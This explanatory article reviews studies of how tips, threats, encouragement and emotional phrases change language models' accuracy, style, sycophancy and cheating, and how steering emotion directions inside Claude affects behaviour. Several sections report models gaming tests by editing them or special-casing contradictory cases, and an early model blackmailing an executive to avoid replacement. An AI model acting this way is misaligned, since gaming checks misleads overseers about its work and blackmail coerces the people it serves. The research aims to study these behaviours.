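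With the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna made this kind of mistake about occupations 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones. The gap rose to 25.7 points with a warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, and to 29.3 points with the offer of a bonus for every specific label. The bonus directly encouraged the wrong answer, but the warning was only about accuracy and still made the model less accurate by the rules of the task.

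This result is stronger than most because Wang and Song used 300 of the public figures to form their hypotheses, fixed the analysis, and then tested it on the other 695, which they had held back. The threat increased the occupation gap by 8.7 points in this second group too.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never filled in a famous person's occupation, age or country from memory under any of the instructions. When the text gave no evidence of gender, however, the bonus for giving a specific label made Claude more accurate and GPT-5.6 Luna less accurate. Claude correctly declined to answer 86.3% of the time with the ordinary instructions, 81.0% with the threat and 92.9% with the bonus. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell from 67.7% with the ordinary instructions to 49.8% with the threat and 51.2% with the bonus.

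## What the phrases change besides accuracy, and what is seen inside the model

An encouraging phrase can change a model's answers without changing their accuracy. The answers may become longer or more cheerful, and on a programming task the model may become more or less likely to cheat. Some of these changes could make an answer seem better to a user without making it more correct. Researchers have also found activation patterns inside one chat model that correspond to emotions such as calm and desperation, and have tested the effects of strengthening or weakening these patterns.

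### Reported motivation and judged quality

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues tested whether models that report more motivation also do better work. They gave 1,305 short tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral. The tasks ranged from explaining code to planning a holiday and counting to a billion. In one session, the model rated its motivation for a task from 1 to 100. In another, it did the task, and GPT-4o scored the result from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including completeness, effort and attention to detail. The researchers averaged the seven scores to measure quality.

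They then repeated both steps with a short message in front of the task. Eight messages gave a reason to try hard, such as a $1,000 reward or a threat of punishment. The other two discouraged effort by presenting the task as meaningless or futile. The table gives averages across the five models for seven of the ten messages.

| Message before the task | Reported motivation (1–100) | Judged quality (1–7) | Length in tokens |
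|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 521 |
| $1,000 reward | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |
| The task is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| The task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |

All eight motivating messages raised average reported motivation, but none raised average quality. The threat of punishment raised reported motivation by 12 points and lowered quality more than calling the task meaningless did.

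Nahum and colleagues describe the effects of the motivating messages as varied, and prefer to look at each model separately because averages can hide differences. But their detailed figures are mostly declines. Across the 40 combinations of five models and eight messages, judged quality fell significantly in 28, showed no clear change in 11 and rose in one, when Gemini read the message about competition (from 5.46 to 5.53). Reported motivation could also rise without a gain in quality. With a message about guilt, Mistral's reported motivation rose from 81 to 90, while its judged quality stayed at 5.11.

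The discouraging messages lowered judged quality in all five models, so evidently a phrase can make answers worse more reliably than it can make them better. But the message about futility also contained the words "no point in trying hard", which a model could treat as an instruction to write a short answer.

More visible effort didn't always mean a better answer either. When GPT-4o received encouragement, its effort score rose from 5.83 to 5.97 and its answers became about 20 tokens longer, but its overall quality score fell from 5.77 to 5.69. The overall score is the average of seven scores, including effort, so the other six must have fallen by a mean of about 0.1. A limit of 1,000 tokens per answer may also have affected some results. Gemini's answers averaged 761 tokens without a message and 845 with the threat of losing money, so the limit probably cut off more answers when the threat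 was used.

Across tasks, models tended to do better work when they reported more motivation, with an average correlation of 0.33. Nahum and colleagues take this as a sign that motivation organises models' behaviour much as it does people's. But task difficulty could also produce this correlation. A model asked to count to a billion, for example, reports little motivation and can't finish within 1,000 tokens. The task set also included 70 requests that a model should refuse and 169 that required physical action. Adding a message is a better test of cause and effect because it changes reported motivation while the task stays the same. In that test, the quality of the work didn't change with reported motivation.

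The messages had a clearer effect on which task a model said it would do. When offered two tasks, the models picked the one with the $1,000 reward 81% of the time and the one described as futile 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% when neither task had a message. The researchers stopped each model before it began the task, so these figures measure only the choice.

GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own, and there was no check on whether they were correct. The lack of a check is probably the bigger problem, because a constant bias toward its own writing would cancel out when comparing two GPT-4o answers. The tasks included mathematics, where a program could have marked some of the answers.

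### Answers that look better to a judge

A direct appeal for good work had a much better result in another experiment. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt presented the task as a competition whose winner would secure funding for a children's hospital. Half of the prompts ended with a statement that the competition was important and a plea to do well. A panel of three language models compared the answers without seeing that ending.

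Answers to the prompts with the exhortation won 76.8% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The rate was above 80% for essays, summaries and reports, and 61.8% for translations. The essays were only 17 words longer on average, and the reports on technical failures 66 words longer. They also used rarer words, and another language model rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the reports' recommendations as more concrete. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answers are, so it will be high if nearly every answer improves slightly and the judges notice. This may partly explain why the result differs from that of Nahum and colleagues, who scored each answer separately. The two studies also used different models and messages.

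Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models write better for a reward they seem to prefer. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes from its choices. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices the researchers had set aside. They then told the model that a winning answer would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom third of its ranking. Answers written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

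The judges therefore preferred the models' writing when the prompt stressed good performance, but not when success would bring about an outcome the models had ranked highly. The researchers didn't test a tip, which also promises something in return for success. When the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", its answers won 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, answers won only 40.5% of the time against answers written without a sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

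None of these tasks had a single correct answer. Translation came closest, because a translation can misstate the original, and the exhortation had its smallest effect there. The significant improvements judges saw in the translations were in fluency and clarity, and a translation can become more fluent without becoming more faithful to the Chinese.

These results suggest that a phrase can raise judged quality without raising accuracy. The large tests of tips, threats and emotional phrases found little average change in accuracy, while this exhortation changed judges' preferences considerably. But the comparison is indirect, because the studies used different phrases, models and tasks. Perhaps the same exhortation would also have helped with mathematics. To settle the question, a researcher would need to measure both accuracy and preference on the same answers. They could, for example, collect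 wrong answers to factual questions, written with and without the phrase, and ask judges which they prefer. Suppose two answers both wrongly say that Scott reached the South Pole first. If judges consistently preferred the one written with the phrase because the phrase had made it more detailed, the phrase would have widened the approval gap.

Length is one way this could happen. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined language models that ranked medical answers. When the same judge ranked answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places. In simulated six-turn conversations, the gain was three places. Longer answers may rank higher partly because they give more useful advice. If each doubling adds 1.31 places, an answer 11% longer, like those Vogel got by offering ChatGPT $200, would rise by only about a fifth of a place.

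A phrase can also change how sure an answer sounds. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* reports that GPT-OSS-20B hedged in three or four of 24 answers when promised praise for caution, and in one of 24 when promised praise for confidence. The promise of praise for caution also made the model's hidden reasoning about 550 characters longer but its visible answers shorter, so the length of the visible answer was a poor guide to how much the model had reasoned.

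### Encouragement and flattery

If encouragement makes a model more flattering, users may mistake the flattery for better work. Patel and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini for both flattery and accuracy. They wrote 17 messages expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity and rated their intensity from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini then generated 415 more. Accuracy changed by about 2% at most.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems, with and without an emotional message. The same model then judged which feedback was more positive. In the table, 0.5 means no difference, and a higher number means the model more often judged the feedback written after the emotional message to be more positive.

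| Message and who wrote it | Arguments | Mathematics | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement, model | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Encouragement, people | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Joy, model | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Joy, people | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Insecurity, model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Insecurity, people | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy. The results for model-written messages fit that conclusion, but encouragement written by people made feedback less positive in two of the three subjects. Some of the human-written messages did not suit the request. For example, one told the model that it had an extremely large chance of solving the problem, which makes little sense when the text that follows is a poem.

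Positive feedback isn't necessarily sycophantic. A good poem deserves praise, and a model may answer a cheerful message in a cheerful tone without changing its assessment. A researcher could test for sycophancy by giving the model mathematical solutions with known mistakes and counting how often it overlooked or excused them after each kind of message. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to write most of the messages, give the feedback and compare the results. This adds another difficulty, which they acknowledge, because the model may respond strongly to its own style of writing and then recognise that style when it judges.

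Although the messages were rated for intensity, the main results combine mild and extreme ones, so they can't show whether stronger emotion had a stronger effect. The paper also reports falls in toxicity of up to 1.9%. According to its description, GPT-4o mini rated the prompts themselves, with and without an emotional message, so these falls could simply mean that an inoffensive sentence had diluted an offensive one.

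### Pressure or permission to cheat

Urgent or threatening messages might affect honesty more than accuracy. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, tested this with four programming tasks that no honest solution can satisfy. One asks for the sum of any list of numbers in a fixed amount of time, which is impossible because a program has to read every number. The model was a very small, 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. After its first attempt, it received its test results and one of eight follow-up messages, then revised its answer. A program searched the final answer for words that suggested honesty, such as "impossible", or a shortcut, such as "special case".

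| Message | What it says about the task or the tests | Shortcut wording | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A narrow shortcut is acceptable | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Urgency | Ship something that works on the visible inputs | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Threat | Only the visible tests count for now | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Approval | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shame | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
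| Encouragement | Honesty is the right move | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Curiosity | The constraint is impossible to satisfy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Calm | The constraint can't be satisfied honestly | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The three messages that led to shortcut wording all permitted a shortcut or drew attention to the visible tests. The approval message said that senior leaders were watching, and the shame message compared the model unfavourably with others on the team. Both applied emotional pressure without that permission, and neither led to shortcut wording. The calm message told the model the right conclusion. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of instructions. Usman also concludes that explicit permission was a stronger trigger than general stress.

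The word search adds to the problem, because some of the phrases it counted appear in the messages. The pressure message contains "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", and the calm message contains "general case", which counted as honest. A model that merely repeated part of the message could therefore score as dishonest after the pressure message or honest after the calm one. A stricter measure is whether the program passed all the visible tests but failed some hidden ones. This happened in three of 20 runs after the pressure message and in none after the calm one. If the messages made no difference, all three cases would follow the same message about 23% of the time.

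The approval message, which gave no permission, may have had an effect. After it, the model's code passed every visible test in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 after the calm message. But the calm message said that a full solution was impossible, which may have discouraged the model from writing working code. A neutral follow-up would have shown whether the approval message raised the number of passing runs or the calm message lowered it.

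*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), a larger test of newer models, found no reliable effect of pressure. It used 20 programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject a palindrome that contained commas. The model had to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but the prompt also said that the task would be accepted only if every test passed. Some prompts added no pressure, while others mentioned repeated failure or a threat of shutdown. The researchers also varied whether the prompt said that a human would review every change. They registered their predictions and analysis before the experiment.

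Cheating meant editing the tests or writing code that handled the contradictory test as a special case. Across 600 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Neither the pressure nor the warning about a reviewer had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, so the choice of model mattered much more than the messages.

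In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority if a test contradicted it. Seven models, including two added since the main experiment, then completed 280 runs without cheating. Eighty of those runs came from the two Claude models, which hadn't cheated before either, but the other five models had cheated in at least 65% of their earlier runs. Clear information about what to do stopped the cheating, which threats had not done.

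Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always stop it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles deliberately built to allow cheating. Some prompts added stress by telling the model it would be replaced if it lost. According to the paper, both stress and instructions to follow the rules had less effect than expected, and some cheating continued even when the prompt expressly forbade it. Each combination of model, puzzle and type of prompt had only ten games, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

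Pressure affected models' stated choices more clearly than their behavior. In another part of their study, Ozer and Nti asked seven models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut in written dilemmas. The models chose the shortcut in one of 700 cases when answering as themselves and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation. Each step up in pressure raised the odds of choosing the shortcut by 40%. But these answers did not reliably predict behavior in the programming runs, since GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas.

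The researchers also asked the models to choose between a small sum today and a larger one later. A sentence about pressure made the models' measured impatience 2.8 times as high in a new conversation, but 12.6 times as high after a first round of answers. A lasting change in patience wouldn't explain such a large difference. Repeating the questions after announcing pressure may itself suggest that the answers should change.

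### Emotion directions inside Claude

Outputs alone can't show whether a message changes anything like an emotional state inside the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activations and identified a pattern characteristic of each emotion. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the model's activations can lie more or less far along it.

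The researchers then checked that the directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. The prompts contained no emotional language and differed only in the size of the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" direction became less active.

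To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which changes the activations while the model is working:

new activations = original activations + strength × direction

Steering with a positive strength makes the model's state more like the chosen emotion, and a negative strength makes it less so. Anthropic applied this to programming tasks with no honest solution. Without steering, activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once its workaround had passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. These steering results are better evidence that the emotional state affects cheating than the rise and fall alone, which could have been a by-product of failing.

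Another test put the model in a fictional company where it was about to be replaced and had found compromising information about the executive in charge. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases, though Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also led to more blackmail, but with a large increase the model revealed the secret to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

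The tone of an answer wasn't a reliable sign of these internal changes. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" caused just as much extra cheating, but the model's written reasoning sometimes remained composed. As Anthropic points out, the directions don't show that the model feels anything.

Usman looked for similar directions in the small Qwen models, with less consistent results. He subtracted the average activations after the calm message from those after each of the other messages. The urgency message produced the largest difference but led to shortcut wording in only three runs, while the pressure message produced the smallest difference and led to shortcut wording in 11. He measured the activations at the end of each response, so the differences may partly reflect what the model had just written.

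He also tried steering on four questions that offered a choice between an honest option and a shortcut. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steering towards pressure raised the probability of the shortcut from 52% to 59%, and steering towards calm lowered it to 45%. In the smaller model, both effects reversed. Four questions are too few to show whether the difference comes from model size.

Anthropic's results don't show that "take a deep breath" works by making a model calmer. Steering changes the activations directly, while a phrase in a prompt is text that the model has to interpret. Reading about an emotion also differs from acting under its influence. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" direction became active when the model read other people's desperate emails, and only later in connection with its own reply. Anthropic found that the directions mostly track whatever emotion is relevant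 to the text at hand, so the words "deep breath" might activate "calm" briefly and have no effect on a calculation several sentences later.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating on impossible tasks, while "take a deep breath" raised PaLM 2-L's score on school mathematics problems, which can be solved honestly. Less cheating wouldn't necessarily mean fewer arithmetic mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude's emotion directions originate in its training on text prediction, so a base model like PaLM 2-L could have had similar ones. To connect them to the phrase, researchers would have to show that the phrase makes "calm" more active while the model solves a problem, that accuracy rises as "calm" does, and that the gain disappears when they hold "calm" at its usual level.

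## Explanations of why such phrases could work, and how well they fit the evidence

At least one model did much better with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", but motivational phrases have barely changed the average accuracy of most newer models. Four explanations could account for this. A model may imitate how people write after such a phrase, or the phrase may lead it to write out more working. Some of the gains may have come from luck and from researchers reporting only the best of many phrases. Preference training may have taught models to react to users' feelings and to what is at stake. All four explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results.

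### Imitating a likely writer

A model predicts text better if it can infer who is probably writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives an example from text-davinci-002 in which someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When the prompt describes Pat as someone who has never seen the demonstration before, the model writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then adds that this is incorrect. The model could produce the correct physics both times, but the prompt changed the belief it gave Pat.

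Andreas also tested the idea on a small artificial dataset. He generated 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed only the statements in set A, others only those in set B, and the rest believed both sets, including any contradictions. He trained a small network to predict the articles without labels showing who wrote them. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for authors who believed set A, it generated articles of that type 89% of the time.

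*Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by a writer known as janus, made a similar argument about GPT models. Scott Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* retells one of its stories, in which a user got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a much better one. Janus argued that the model first continued a text about the question, and that the new wording led it to continue one in which a very intelligent machine answered. The story is a third-hand anecdote, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

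Marks and colleagues extend the argument to chat models. They describe post-training as evidence about which of the base model's characters the Assistant is. This evidence leaves some uncertainty, so the words of a conversation can still change which version of the Assistant replies. An encouraging phrase might work this way if people who write after such phrases tend to be more careful.

### A worked example

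A small calculation shows how imitation could raise accuracy and why the effect might fade. Suppose a model has learned from careful writers, who are right 80% of the time, and casual writers, who are right 50% of the time. A certain phrase appears twice as often before careful writing as before casual writing. If the model puts 40% of its weight on careful writers, its accuracy without the phrase is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%, or 62%. Bayes' rule then gives the weight on careful writers after the phrase:

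new weight = (old weight × ratio) / (old weight × ratio + 1 − old weight)

With a ratio of 2, the weight on careful writers rises from 40% to 57%, and accuracy rises to 67%. But if post-training has already put 95% of the weight on careful writers, accuracy starts at 78.5% and the phrase raises it only to 79.2%. The table also includes a lower starting weight and a discouraging phrase that is twice as common before casual writing as before careful writing.

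| Weight on careful writers | Accuracy with no phrase | With the encouraging phrase | With the discouraging phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.0% | 55.5% | 51.6% |
| 40% | 62.0% | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| 95% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 77.1% |

The encouraging phrase helps most when the rest of the prompt leaves unclear what kind of writer the model should imitate. It can't raise accuracy above 80%, however strongly it suggests care, because the careful writers are wrong 20% of the time. In the bottom row, the discouraging phrase lowers accuracy about twice as much as the encouraging one raises it. Nahum and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in judged quality, which fell in all five of their models after discouraging messages. But it also fell after most of the motivating messages, which this calculation doesn't predict.

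These numbers are all invented, and a real phrase could have a much larger effect if careful and casual writers differed more. TruthfulQA should be a favourable case, because people often answer its questions wrongly. Andreas describes a test in which models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. The rate rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a thoughtful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

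This is good evidence that context can change which of its possible answers a model gives. But the Professor Smith prompt also stated that the professor wanted to answer truthfully, and it included truthful answers to other questions. It therefore gave the models much more information about the desired answer than the offer of a tip or "take a deep breath" does. Even with this help, the models got 42% of the questions wrong.

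### Buggy code and labelled text

If models imitate the quality of the text they are continuing, bad code in a prompt should lead to more bad code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Codex, a language model further trained on Python code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, Codex wrote buggier code than it did after good code, even when it was told to write correct code.

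Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results with clean and buggy prompts was wider. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) interprets this as unwanted imitation, because buggy code is often followed by more buggy code, and a better predictor will reproduce that pattern more closely. Chen and colleagues thought the unfamiliarity of the buggy input was unlikely to matter much, since the public code used for training contains plenty of similar mistakes.

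Correctness can also fall without any imitation of a careless programmer. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on finishing programs whose existing lines contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, success rates fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. When the researchers read failed answers from the best model, they often found the same completions it wrote for clean code, which would fail in a broken program but don't imitate a bad programmer. In other cases, the model may have detected the problem but failed to work around it. The growing gap in Codex is therefore better evidence for imitation than the size of the fall in this later test.

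Training on labelled text gives more direct control over what a model associates with a cue. Andreas cites models from 2019 that were easier to control because they received information about a text's author. If a developer labelled training text as good or bad, a model could learn to write better after the "good" label. That label would be a much clearer signal than an offer of a tip, which may appear before all sorts of writing.

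The wording around an example can also change what a model learns from it. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly harmful, even though the code was essentially the same. Imitation explains this well, because inserting a security flaw unasked suggests malice, while doing so on request suggests only obedience. However, these experiments changed the model's parameters, which a phrase in a prompt doesn't do.

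### An explanation that can fit too much

The main weakness of the imitation account is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. A supporter could say that a $200 tip improved an answer because the model imitated a well-paid professional, or made it worse because the model imitated online exchanges in which strangers promise money. The account could therefore fit both of Salinas and Morstatter's findings, that tips raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model and lowered that of the largest.

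The same problem affects the evidence from insecure code. Most programmers who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the trained models had remained harmless, a supporter could have said that imitation predicted this. One reply is that nobody had asked for the flaws in the training examples, which makes them harder to excuse as carelessness. Another is that the trained model should be compared with the original, so malice only needs to be more likely after training than before, even if it remains rare. Still, a prediction made before the experiment would be more convincing than either argument. Marks and colleagues write that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their account.

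The effects of emotional phrases are particularly hard to predict. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations could move a model's internal activations away from the region typical of the Assistant and make its behaviour less like the Assistant's. A plea about the user's career might therefore suggest careful work, or it might make the model less like the competent professional that post-training produced, and either result would fit the explanation.

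Researchers could test this account on a model whose training text is public. They could find passages where a phrase comes before a question, check how often the answer that follows is right, and compare that with similar passages without the phrase. This would give them an estimate of the ratio in the worked example, which they could use to predict whether the phrase will help before trying it on the model.

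### Writing out more working

The simplest explanation of the early gains is that phrases such as "Let's think step by step" made models show their working. A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to finish a long calculation before writing the answer. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. Andreas points out that these results also take up some of the text a model can consider at once, which was only a few thousand tokens in 2022.

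If this explanation is right, the phrases should help most with problems that need several steps. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that step-by-step reasoning helped strongly mainly in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" fits this pattern, because it includes an instruction to work in steps and its best-known results came from school mathematics.

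The gains should also shrink when models reason without being asked. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this in *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025). Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning, particularly those that didn't work in steps by default, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20–80% longer. The practical guide *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) quotes gains of 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini from these tests.

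This explains the phrases' declining usefulness at least as well as imitation does, without assuming anything about careful and casual writers. But the two explanations overlap. A base model may write out steps after "Let's think step by step" because people do so after similar words. If so, imitation would lead the model to write out the steps, and writing them out would improve its answer.

Extra working can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues found a 22-point difference on PaLM 2-L between "Let's think step by step" and a similar sentence, though both ask for steps. The Professor Smith prompt doesn't obviously call for a calculation either. Extra working is also a weak explanation for purely motivational phrases unless the model reasons for longer after them. Researchers could check this by counting the tokens of working with and without a tip. They could also give the model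 the same written working in both cases and see whether the tip still changed its final answer.

### Luck and the best of many phrases

Yang and colleagues scored up to 850 candidate phrases on about 260 problems, so luck could have raised the best score considerably. If a phrase's true accuracy were 75%, its measured score would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and the best of 850 equally good phrases could by chance score almost nine points above its true accuracy. The actual inflation would probably be smaller, because the researchers tested every phrase on the same problems, which makes the scores tend to rise and fall together.

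Luck of this kind is a poor explanation for PaLM 2-L's large improvement, because it would disappear on new questions. The "deep breath" phrase did as well on the test problems as on the training problems, although in searches on other reasoning tasks, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was often 5–20% higher on the training questions than on the test questions. They also generated 50 phrases in a single round instead of improving them over many rounds, and none did better than the starting phrase, "Let's solve the problem".

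Selection is a much better explanation for the general reputation of such phrases. Most of the headline gain from the 11 emotional phrases, for example, came from picking the best one afterwards. Users' reports can involve the same kind of selection without any intention to mislead, because a person who gets a better answer after trying a phrase has something to post about, while someone who sees no change probably doesn't.

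Picking the best of many phrases can also favor one whose effect is real but limited to one model. Suppose each of 20 phrases raises or lowers a model's accuracy by a few points for reasons specific to that model. The best phrase will keep its advantage on new questions but may lose it on another model. This could be true of the "deep breath" phrase, which helped PaLM 2-L on other tests but wasn't the top phrase in the searches with text-bison. Showing that a phrase works generally therefore requires testing it on other models as well as on new questions.

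Neither kind of selection explains how a phrase changes an answer. Chance can't explain the smallest Llama 2 model's gain with a $10 tip, and it can't easily explain why a threat made GPT-5.6 Luna less accurate.

### Learning to respond to feelings and stakes

Raters may want a different reply for someone who sounds frightened than for someone who asks the same question calmly, and preference training could teach a model to make that distinction. In the tuning formula, an emotional phrase would then change the reward gap, whereas under imitation it changes the starting probabilities. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of giving a warm reply to anyone, and raters give warmth a reward of 1 only when the user sounds upset. At a β of 1, warm replies stay at 30% for calm users but rise to about 54% for upset ones. Because this reward is for warmth alone, it doesn't train the model to get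 more sums right.

This explanation predicts that emotional phrases will change style and judged quality more than accuracy. The study by Zhou and Ackerman fits, because an appeal to do well made judges prefer the models' writing. The study by Nahum and colleagues fits less well, because motivating messages didn't improve average judged quality.

Training with checkable rewards should weaken any effect these phrases have on accuracy. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns the same reward whether or not the prompt offers a tip, so this training doesn't teach the model to be more accurate when offered one. But stakes can still affect accuracy if the model treats them as information about which answer the user wants. This may be why a bonus for specific labels led GPT-5.6 Luna to guess more often.

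The main objection is that models can respond to emotion without preference training. Anthropic found that Claude's emotion directions came from text prediction. Marks and colleagues say they know of no way Claude's post-training would directly encourage it to express distress or joy. They think it more likely that the model draws on how people react in similar situations. Preference training may then strengthen, weaken or redirect a response the base model already had.

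Researchers could test for the proposed reward without training a new chat model. They could use a public reward model to score the same two answers, one warm and one plain, after a neutral request and after an emotional one. If the gap between the scores didn't change, training a chat model with that reward model would not specifically encourage warmth toward emotional users. They could repeat the test with a correct answer and a wrong one to see whether emotion also changes how much accuracy affects the score.

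### Comparing models before and after tuning

Testing the same phrase on a model's base and tuned versions would help show whether its effect comes from imitation or from preference training. If the phrase changes the base model's answers, preference training isn't necessary for the effect. If it changes only the tuned version's answers, post-training is the more likely cause, though not necessarily the part that uses preferences.

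Several studies come close to making this comparison. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, but the prefix they gave GPT-3 contained much more than encouragement. Kojima and colleagues tried "Let's think step by step" on both GPT-3 and the InstructGPT series, but that phrase specifies a method, and the models differed in more than preference training.

Yang and colleagues tested phrases on the base version of PaLM 2-L and used the instruction-tuned version only to propose them. The closest available comparison is with text-bison, another tuned model from the PaLM 2 family. Each model's best phrase raised the log odds of a correct answer, by about 2.1 for base PaLM 2-L and 0.5 for text-bison, so text-bison's higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its smaller gain. But the researchers placed the phrases at the start of PaLM 2-L's answers and before or after the question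 for text-bison, so the difference could come from the position of the phrase or from the models themselves.

Other studies have compared base models with their tuned versions, but without testing motivational phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the calibration of six open models before and after tuning. Marks and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message about a coin toss. In one example, heads meant that Claude would solve a dice probability problem, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water supply. The tuned model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

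A tuned model that only predicted text should have no such preference about a fair coin, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own replies. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the text too. A phrase may therefore not affect a chat model in the same way as its base model. A direct test would give both models the same questions with a motivational phrase, a neutral sentence of similar length and no added sentence, then measure accuracy, tone and the amount of working separately. The added sentence would also have to stay in the same position, because Yang and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of position from that of tuning.
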